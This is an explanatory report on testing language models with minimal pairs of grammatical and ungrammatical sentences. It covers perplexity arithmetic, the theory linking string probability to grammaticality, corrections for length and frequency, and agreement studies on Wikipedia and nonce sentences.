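# Testing language models with grammatical violations: what the tests reveal about learned structure and how they compare with perplexity

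## How a grammatical-violation test and a perplexity score are computed

A grammatical-violation test checks whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned a particular rule of a language. A researcher writes two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The second contains a grammatical violation, a deliberate change that breaks one rule. Two such sentences, only one of which is grammatical, are called a minimal pair. The model passes on that pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, studied verb agreement this way in LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, extended the comparison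 to whole sentences and to several rules.

Perplexity, the more common measure of a language model, averages prediction quality over all the words of a text. A word may be predictable because of grammar, but also because it belongs to a set phrase or fits the topic, and perplexity doesn't separate these reasons. Marvin and Linzen pointed out that most sentences are grammatically simple and that nearby words are enough to predict most of what follows. A model can therefore score well on average while failing on the few sentences where the grammar is hard. Most of the agreement cases that Linzen and colleagues took from Wikipedia were also easy, since the nouns before the verb were enough to determine its form about 95% of the time. Researchers use violation tests alongside perplexity to examine the hard cases separately.

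### What a language model outputs

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. In English, most tokens are whole words, but a 12-word German title in the same textbook is split into 27 tokens. When a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

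*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. To write text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot user sees only the drawn tokens, but a researcher running a violation test needs the probabilities.

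The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is at most one, so the product shrinks with every token, and for a long text it becomes too small for a computer to store. Software avoids this by working with log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, so the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean a more probable sentence.

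### From surprisal to perplexity

A word's surprisal is its negative log-probability given the words before it. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable words have higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Loss is the average surprisal per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. (If the logarithms are to base 2, the exponential is a power of 2; the perplexity comes out the same.) Written with probabilities instead of logarithms, the formula is:

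perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Take a text of four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 2 |

The average surprisal is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.83. The four probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is also about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

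Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this reading with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is only 1.89, because the high probability of the four reds outweighs the low probability of "blue".

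Training loss and perplexity share this arithmetic, but they usually come from different text. During training, software computes the loss on a batch of training text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower it. Developers then usually measure perplexity on held-out text, which they kept out of training, because a model can reach a low loss by fitting the sentences it trained on without learning much that carries over to new ones. If test sentences leak into the training data, the model gives them inflated probabilities, which makes the perplexity artificially low. Even without a leak, developers who consult the same test text repeatedly may end up tuning the model to it. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend using a separate development set for everyday checks and keeping the test set for the end.

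A perplexity score means little by itself. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models, which predict a word from at most a few words before it, on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On another 1.5 million words from the newspaper, perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the model that used one preceding word, and 109 for the model that used two. These scores are comparable because all three models had the same test text and vocabulary. Comparisons are unreliable between models that divide text into tokens differently, because their scores are averaged over different numbers of tokens.

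### Scoring a minimal pair

The most familiar test concerns number agreement, the rule that certain words, such as a verb and its subject, must match in being singular or plural. In "The keys are on the table", a model could get the verb right by matching it to the last noun before it. That shortcut fails in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", because the last noun before the verb, "cabinet", is singular while the subject, "keys", is plural. A noun that stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so an n-gram model with a fixed window cannot follow the rule in general.

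To score the pair, the researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and reads off the probabilities of the two verb forms. Suppose they are 0.03 for "are" and 0.01 for "is" (all figures in this example are invented). The natural log-probabilities are about −3.51 and −4.61. "Are" is three times as probable, so the model passes. Both probabilities are small because the other 96% goes to other words that could follow "cabinet", such as "in" or "that", but this does not affect the result.

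If the held-out text contains "The keys to the cabinet are", only the probability of "are", 0.03, enters the perplexity average at that position. A second model that gave "are" 0.03 and "is" 0.05 would fail the grammatical test, but that word would contribute the same amount to its perplexity average as to the first model's.

The usual score is minimal-pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence, or its critical word, the higher probability by any margin. Guessing yields 50% on such pairs, but other designs have different baselines, so an accuracy of 60% means different things in different designs. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) compares one correct form of a noun with two incorrect ones and counts a success only if the correct form is more probable than both, so guessing yields about 33%. *A Systematic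 Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) often requires several comparisons to be correct at once, which puts its random baseline at about 25% overall.

### One word or the whole sentence

Comparing two forms of a single word is quick, but Marvin and Linzen noted two conditions for it. The violation must lie in one word, and the words before it must contain everything needed to judge it. Agreement between a verb and an earlier subject meets both. Their counterexample is this pair:

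- No students have ever lived here.
- Most students have ever lived here.

The second sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that generally needs a negation such as "no" to be acceptable. The sentences differ in their first word, but "Most" is fine until "ever" appears. Comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Most" would only measure which word more often begins a sentence.

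Comparing complete sentences avoids this problem. Suppose that "Most" is twice as probable as "No" at the start, and that "ever" is a hundred times as probable after "No students have" as after "Most students have". If the remaining words are equally probable in both sentences, the grammatical sentence is fifty times as probable overall, although comparing only the first words would have favored the ungrammatical one.

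The same example shows the method's weakness. The frequency of "Most" counts toward the total, so if "ever" had been only one and a half times as probable after "No students have", the model would have failed even though "ever" was more probable in the grammatical sentence. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing surprisal only in the critical region of each sentence, which here would mean comparing "ever" in its two contexts and leaving out the first words. Both methods need carefully matched sentences because, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues, a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar.

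For agreement pairs, single-word and whole-sentence scoring give similar results. When two sentences begin with the same words, a left-to-right model assigns those words the same probability in both, so they cancel in the comparison. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore scored "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good" by comparing the log-probabilities of "is good." and "are good." given "The teacher". Comparing the full sentences would give the same result. Only the words after the verb can make the result differ from a single-word comparison. In the cabinet example, "are" was three times as probable as "is", so the whole-sentence score would reverse the result only if the rest of the sentence were more than three times as probable after "is" as after "are".

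Some researchers state the whole-sentence criterion in terms of perplexity, which can cause confusion. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) describes a pass on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, as a lower perplexity for the grammatical sentence. This is the formula given above applied to one sentence, not to a long held-out text. If two sentences have the same number of tokens, perplexity ranks them the same way as total probability. If they don't, the two rankings can disagree. For example, a five-token sentence with a log-probability of −20 has a higher total than a six-token sentence with −21, but a lower average per token (−4 against −3.5) and therefore a higher perplexity.

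### What counts as black-box

Violation tests are a form of black-box evaluation, in the sense that the researcher supplies text and reads the output without examining the network's internal workings. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes sampling probabilities as grey-box access, meaning limited access to a system's inner workings, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access. Those distinctions make sense for auditors, who may have only a product's replies to work with. From here on, this report uses "black-box" in the wider sense, which is also established for language models in general. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, describe the network as a black box that takes tokens as input and outputs a probability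 distribution.

The difference determines which models a researcher can test. Chat windows don't show probabilities. Some companies return them through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model, but often only some of them. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 of the most probable tokens. According to *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing model outputs, the public API for Anthropic's Claude models did not return log-probabilities.

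A researcher can sometimes score a pair from a truncated list of tokens. If "are" is on the list and "is" is missing, "are" must be at least as probable as "is". If both are missing, the researcher can't score the pair. Scoring a whole sentence is harder because it requires a probability for every token the researcher supplied, but the interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues describe return values for the tokens of the model's response. These values also fluctuate. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probability of a given token varied around an average from one request to the next. If two words are nearly tied, this variation could change which one scores higher.

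Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and compute the probability of any token in any sentence. Kryvosheieva and Levy did this with five families of openly available models, using a software library that calculates log-probabilities. Although the researcher has the weights, the test uses them only to run the model.

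## Theory: what sentence probability can and cannot say about grammar

Because perplexity is an average, errors in a few rare positions barely change it. Suppose, using invented figures, one token in 1,000 is a verb after an attractor, and two models give identical probabilities everywhere else. On those verbs, the first model gives the correct form a probability of 0.09 and the second gives it 0.01. The surprisals differ by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, as the bit is for base 2). Spread over 1,000 tokens, this adds about 0.0022 nats per token to the second model's loss. If the first model has a perplexity of 20, the second has 20 × e^0.0022, or about 20.04.

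Now suppose that both models give the wrong verb form a probability of 0.03. The first model passes every attractor pair and the second fails every one, although their perplexities differ by only about 0.2%. The second model could close that gap by raising the probability of every token in the text by about 0.2%, for instance by learning more set phrases. Even a model that gave the correct verb a probability of one in a million would have a perplexity of only about 20.23. A later section covers the evidence on how far the two scores diverge in real models.

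Scoring pairs avoids the averaging, but it treats probability as evidence of grammaticality, and linguists have long kept the two apart.

### Why probability is not grammaticality

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both strings were extremely improbable when Chomsky wrote, yet English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox, Song, Mahowald and Levy) quotes his more general prediction that, in a ranking of word sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

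Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, explain why no fixed probability threshold could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all possible sentences sum to 1, so at most 1/t sentences can have a probability above a threshold t. With a threshold of 0.01, there could be no more than 100 grammatical sentences. A lower threshold allows more, but still a finite number, whereas a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences because a speaker can always make a longer one. Language models give every string a probability above zero, so for any ungrammatical string, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable.

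The problem also affects everyday sentences. One of Lau and colleagues' examples, a sentence about hunting and firepower, occurs once among the almost 5 million sentences of the British National Corpus. Native speakers gave it an average rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4, but its probability must be far below one in 5 million, because finding it again in a second corpus of that size would be very surprising. Similarly, "I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable, because "yak" is a rare word.

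Lau and colleagues still saw a link between probability and acceptability. People mostly produce acceptable sentences, so acceptable sentences together account for most of the probability, and an acceptable sentence is more probable than an unacceptable one when other things are equal. They also argued that a speaker's knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, describe this as the idea that string probability could be the basis of an adequate theory of grammar. A violation test relies on a much weaker assumption, that a difference in probability reflects a difference in grammaticality when other things are equal.

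### Separating the message from the grammar

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors worked out when other things are equal. In their account, a sentence can be improbable because people seldom want to express its message or because it contains an error. They define a message as a meaning together with a choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. This definition simplifies the mathematics because it gives each message exactly one grammatical form.

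Let m be a message, and let g be 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of a string of words s is:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that a writer wants to express m. P(g | m) is the probability that the writer expresses it with an error or without one, depending on the value of g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the resulting string is s.

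The framework also needs a model of how errors arise. Each further error has a small probability ε, so the probability of making exactly d errors is (1 − ε) × ε^d. At each error, the writer could make any of K different mistakes, which the model treats as equally likely. For a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one particular error, this gives:

P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(ungrammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

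These are approximations because either string could also be a version of another message containing an error. Dividing the first line by the second cancels the message's probability and leaves K/ε. If writers make an error in one sentence in a hundred (ε = 0.01) and could make 50 different mistakes (K = 50), the grammatical sentence is 5,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner. The table applies these invented values to a common message and a rare one.

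| Message | P(m) | Grammatical sentence | Same sentence with one particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is 5,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, but the ungrammatical version of the common message is 20 times as probable as the grammatical version of the rare one. A model that reproduced these probabilities perfectly would pass both pairs but still rank some ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones.

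A researcher who chooses sentence pairs carelessly can record a failure that has nothing to do with grammar. Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is fully grammatical, but "he" is far more common in text than "Cordelia". If a model gives the second sentence the higher probability, the reason may be the rare name rather than the reflexive pronoun.

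### The moon example

The framework's standard illustration uses eight strings, formed by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. The other five have no message of their own in this framework, but readers can usually guess the intended message from the nearest grammatical string. For example, "A moon emerge" is one change away from "A moon emerges" and two changes away from each of the others, so the writer most likely meant "A moon emerges".

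Writers mention the Moon more often than they mention several moons. Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors computed the surprisal of all eight strings with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The three grammatical strings had lower surprisal on average than the five ungrammatical ones, but strings with "moon" also tended to have lower surprisal than strings with "moons". As a result, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

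These two strings differ by a single letter and count as one of the seven minimal pairs in the example, but a one-word difference is not enough to hold the message constant. "The moon emerge" is also one change away from "The moon emerges", so it gains probability from that much more common message. The usual agreement test avoids this problem by changing the verb and keeping the noun, as in "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", so that the likeliest message behind both strings is the same.

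### Three predictions and their tests

Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors derived three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Most pairs came from existing test collections, including BLiMP. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger open-weight model from Meta, for English, and a smaller model from each family for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are positively correlated. The probability of each sentence depends on the probability of their shared message, so a pair with a probable grammatical sentence should also have a relatively probable ungrammatical one. If probability depended only on grammaticality, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero, whatever its partner's was. The researchers found a strong positive correlation in both languages.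 It generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate network that represents sentences as vectors.

These results fit the framework but are a weak test of it. The two sentences of a pair share most of their words, so their probabilities would probably correlate under almost any language model, including an n-gram model. The correlation does show that a single sentence's probability mostly reflects things other than whether the sentence is grammatical.

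The second prediction is that the matched pairs with the largest drop in human rating will also have the largest drop in log-probability. People's ratings of a sentence depend on how plausible its message is as well as on its grammar, but within a pair the message should cancel from the ratings, just as it does from the probabilities. To test the prediction, the researchers used 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale.

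Some of these pairs had little in common, such as one that joined a grammatical sentence about bruised apples to "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling. Among the rest, differences in rating correlated with differences in log-probability in both languages. In English, the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as the framework predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear trend, perhaps because the set is small and varies less in how closely its sentences match. The researchers also suggested that the network they used to compare Chinese meanings may have been too weak.

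This is better evidence than the first result because it connects the size of a probability difference, which minimal-pair accuracy ignores, to something outside the model.

The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. To test it, the researchers pooled the sentences from five English collections and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. With two models and five ways of scoring a sentence, including corrections for length and word frequency, the AUC never exceeded 0.75. On standard minimal-pair comparisons, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

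Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one. A minimal-pair test compares each sentence with its own partner, while the AUC compares it with any ungrammatical sentence in the pool. The small gap between 0.75 and 80% is not an exact measure of the difference, because 0.75 is an upper limit over all the scores and the two figures come from slightly different collections.

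In this framework, the AUC depends on how much the probabilities of messages vary, as well as on the penalty for an error. A grammatical sentence gets a lower probability than an unrelated ungrammatical one only if the ungrammatical one's message is more than K/ε times as probable. With the invented values above, that factor is 5,000, or about 8.5 nats. Suppose that the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve, and that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences express the same range of messages. With the same penalty for an error, the AUC is about 0.89 if the standard deviation is 5 nats, 0.73 if it is 10 and 0.62 if it is 20. If the ungrammatical sentences express more common messages than the grammatical ones, the AUC can fall below 0.5.

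In the framework, poor separation is compatible with the fact that language models almost always write grammatical text, though Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors call the combination counterintuitive. With ε at 0.01, about 99% of the sentences a model writes are error-free. The remaining 1% is spread over a vast number of flawed strings, some of them versions of very common messages. Such a string, though the model seldom produces it, can be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something unusual.

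If the two sentences in every pair conveyed exactly the same message and the models reproduced the probabilities of real text, the grammatical sentence should get the higher probability almost every time, but accuracy was 80%. In the pairs that the models failed, either the messages differed too much or the models had not learned the contrast well enough, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

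### Correcting for length and word frequency

When researchers score sentences individually rather than in pairs, they can try to adjust the scores for length and word frequency. In the table below, p is the log-probability that the model gives a sentence, n is the number of tokens, and u is the sentence's unigram log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' overall frequencies.

| Score | Formula | What it corrects |
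|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | p | Nothing |
| Mean log-probability | p / n | Length |
| Penalised log-probability (PenLP) | p / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8 | Length, less strongly |
| Syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) | (p − u) / n | Length and word frequency |
| MORCELA | (p − βu + γ) / n | Both, by amounts fitted to each model |

Raw log-probability tends to fall as a sentence gets longer. Mean log-probability adjusts for this by dividing by the number of tokens, which gives the negative of the loss on the sentence. PenLP, which *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) includes among the widely used measures, divides by a number that grows more slowly than the length. When length increases from 5 tokens to 20, PenLP's divisor about doubles, while the simple mean's quadruples.

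SLOR also corrects for word frequency. Suppose that "cat" makes up one word in 10,000 of a large corpus and "yak" one in a million, and that a model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 after "I saw a". The sentence with "cat" is then 100 times as probable as the one with "yak". But each noun is 100 times as probable in this context as it is overall, so the two sentences have the same SLOR. To compute SLOR, we divide each word's probability in context by its overall frequency, take the logarithm, and average the results over the words in the sentence.

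Lau and colleagues tested these corrections on older models, each trained on about 100 million words. To get sentences of varying quality, they machine-translated English sentences into another language and back, then paid native speakers to rate the results. On 2,500 such sentences from Wikipedia, the raw log-probabilities of a recurrent neural network correlated with the average ratings at 0.44. The correlation was 0.46 for mean log-probability and 0.57 for SLOR. For comparison, an individual rater's judgments correlated with the average of the others at roughly 0.74 to 0.78.

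The corrections can also weaken the correlation. On 133 example sentences from a syntax textbook, SLOR lowered it from 0.35 to 0.25 for the same network. A simple n-gram model did much better with another score, based only on the word that was least probable relative to its frequency. Lau and colleagues suggested that this was because the textbook sentences were short and often contained the violation in a single word. In long sentences with many small faults, a single word is less informative. The best correction depends on the kind of sentence, so any single formula is hard to defend as a general measure of grammaticality.

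Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found that the right correction for word frequency and sentence length depends on the model. SLOR gives word frequency the same weight as the model's log-probability and applies the same correction to every model. Their alternative, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers, β for word frequency and γ for length. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. They estimated both numbers separately for 16 models from two open-weight families, Pythia and OPT, using human ratings of 1,450 English sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*.

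MORCELA predicted the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gains in correlation were 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log-probability. The fitted β was always below 1 and γ always above 0, so SLOR had corrected too strongly for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, which Tjuatja and colleagues attributed to their better use of context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in an article about chemistry, and a larger model is better at predicting it there.

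MORCELA, however, needs human ratings before it can score anything. Tjuatja and colleagues always tested it on sentences left out of the fitting, so the improvement does not come from memorising the ratings. But the score then measures how well a model's probabilities can be made to predict people's judgments, not whether the model has learned a particular rule. None of these formulas corrects for how likely the message itself is. "The moons emerge" is still less likely to be written than "The moon emerges" after any adjustment for length and word frequency.

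As Tjuatja and colleagues note, a well-made set of minimal pairs can control strictly for length and frequency, so no formula is needed to estimate their effects afterwards.

### Should a real test need pairs?

Some critics object to the pairing itself. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a second version of it. If a language model needs the comparison, they wrote, this is already "an inherent discrepancy from humans". They argued that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they found no good threshold. They also objected that researchers were holding models to an easier standard by comparing models' scores on pairs with people's judgments of single sentences.

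Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors accept the finding about thresholds but not the conclusion. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* shows that the overlap would appear even if a model had learned the grammar well, because a sentence's probability also contains the probability of its message. A failed threshold therefore can't distinguish a model that knows the rule from one that doesn't. On the question of fairness, they argue that a test should suit the system it examines, and they compare the demand for a threshold to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Language models learn to predict text, and no part of that training asks them to keep grammaticality separate from plausibility in one number. (Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical raises other problems, which a later section covers.)

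Paired comparisons are informative, but they don't show that models are similar to people. Speakers can recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical on its own, and a model's probability for that sentence doesn't provide an equivalent judgment. Leivada and colleagues are right that high accuracy on pairs is not evidence of this ability. The pairs test only whether breaking a rule lowers a sentence's probability when its message stays the same.

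The reply also depends on several assumptions about how people write:

- Errors must be rare, and about equally rare for every message. Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors acknowledge that this may fail for very complex sentences, such as those with three clauses nested inside one another. If the error rate there were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the advantage of the grammatical sentence would shrink from 5,000 to 500.
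- The different possible mistakes must be about equally likely. If half of all errors in a certain kind of sentence were the same mistake, the correct version would be only 200 times as probable as the version with that mistake, again with an error rate of 0.01.
- The ungrammatical sentence must not be close to a much more common message. The pair "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" breaks this condition.

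Moderate departures from the first two assumptions reduce the grammatical sentence's advantage but don't reverse it, at least with these figures. A departure from the third is more serious because it can change which sentence has the higher probability, so the researcher has to guard against it when writing each pair.

The framework describes the probabilities of sentences in real text, so applying it to a language model also assumes that the model has learned those probabilities reasonably well. Hu, Wilcox and their co-authors considered this plausible for medium-sized and larger models trained on large amounts of internet text. But a model could match the probabilities of common sentences by storing frequent word sequences and still fail on unusual ones. The framework concerns only the probabilities of strings, so it can't show whether a model that passes a pair did so by tracking the subject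 or by recognising a familiar phrase.

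## Tests made from sentences found in corpora

The first violation tests of neural language models used sentences from corpora, which are collections of existing text. A corpus can supply millions of sentences, and researchers can make an ungrammatical version of each by changing one verb from singular to plural or the reverse. But natural text also contains many familiar phrases, and later tests are designed to keep models from relying on them.

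### Wikipedia sentences

Linzen and colleagues started this line of work in 2016 with about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, each containing a present-tense verb. A network received the words before the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. The original verb was the correct answer, so nobody had to identify the subject by hand. The researchers reserved 90% of the sentences for testing to include enough rare constructions.

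Their main network was not a language model but a small LSTM that they trained only to make this choice. It chose wrongly in 0.83% of the test sentences. To find out how much of this success required grammar, they trained similar networks on the nouns alone, in their original order. Without verbs or function words such as "of" and "that", these networks had little evidence of which noun was the subject. They still had low error rates overall, but not when the last noun before the verb was an attractor:

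| Words the network received | Error on all sentences | Error when the last noun before the verb was an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.83% | 6.5% with singular subjects, 5.4% with plural subjects |
| Common nouns only | 4.2% | 46.4% |
| Common nouns, proper names and pronouns | 4.5% | 40% |

A low overall error rate was therefore poor evidence that a network had learned the rule, for the same reason that low perplexity was. The network with only common nouns failed almost half of the sentences in the last column, but its two error rates are consistent only if these sentences made up no more than about 9% of the test set. With four attractors, the error rate of the noun-only networks reached 84%, against 17.6% for the network that received all words. Random guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50%, so the attractors were leading the noun-only networks to the wrong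 choice.

The network given all words relied heavily on function words. When the attractor was in a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% if the writer had omitted it, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as a language model and compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the original verb, such as "writes" and "write". Later researchers adopted this version of the test. The language model failed on 6.78% of the sentences, more than the noun-only networks, and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the noun-only networks were trained to predict the verb's number and the language model wasn't.

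Google's much larger LSTM language model did little better, although it had 1.04 billion parameters and some of the best perplexity scores of its time. On the same sample of sentences with one attractor, it got 28.5% wrong and the small language model got 32.6% wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement, and that networks needed direct training on it.

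### Nonce sentences in four languages

Even when a sentence contains an attractor, a model can choose the correct verb form from meaning rather than grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could prefer "bark" to "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by using nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless.

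Gulordava et al. (2018) started from treebanks, collections of sentences that annotators have marked with parts of speech and grammatical relations. In Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, they searched for constructions in which two words always agreed in number and at least three other words stood between them. Each construction had to occur at least ten times in the singular and ten times in the plural. They found only two in English: a subject and verb with a clause between them, and two verbs joined by a conjunction. They found 21 in Russian, partly because more Russian words mark number.

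For each original sentence, the researchers made nine nonce versions by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and form, leaving function words in place. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The meanings of words like "shuttle" and "insurance" don't help a model choose between "finds" and "find".

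They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in each language and compared them with two simpler methods. One always picked whichever form was more frequent in the training text. The other was a 5-gram model, which uses only the four preceding words. The table gives percent accuracy on the original sentences, then on the nonce sentences.

| Language | Original sentences in the test | More frequent form | 5-gram model | LSTM |
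|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 / 54.0 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as picking the more frequent form, so short word sequences were of almost no use. The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points but stayed far above both. It must have used something other than stored phrases, since it could hardly have encountered phrases like "honesty insurance and finds" in training. (Gulordava and colleagues also found that LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to score higher, a relation that a later section examines.)

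The English figures are the least reliable. There are only 41 original sentences, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the average combines opposite changes in the two constructions. From original to nonce sentences, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% on subjects and verbs but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% on joined verbs. The researchers traced the low score on the original joined verbs to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also be acceptable, so the model may have been right about some of the sentences it failed.

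To find out how hard the task is for people, the researchers gave native speakers the Italian sentences, each cut off before the word in question. The speakers chose the correct form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce ones, only two or three points more than the LSTM. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower on the nonce sentences for the speakers and 6.6 points lower for the model, so a drop of that size is not evidence that a model relies on familiar phrases more than people do. Some nonce sentences are hard to read. Given a phrase that meant "orchard of truly pedestrian rules", both the speakers and the model tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules" instead of "orchard".

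### The 2016 conclusion revised

Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on the Wikipedia test from 2016. Both the test and their training text came from Wikipedia, so they first removed 187 test sentences that the model had trained on. Their model did far better than Google's and came close to the 2016 network trained directly on verb number, which showed that a model could learn verb number well from next-word prediction alone. They credited careful tuning of the training settings but did not establish which differences mattered.

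In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that LSTM language models learn agreement if they have enough capacity, a similar result on the same test. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google's model had 8,192 units in each layer, while the networks that Gulordava and colleagues trained had at most 650.

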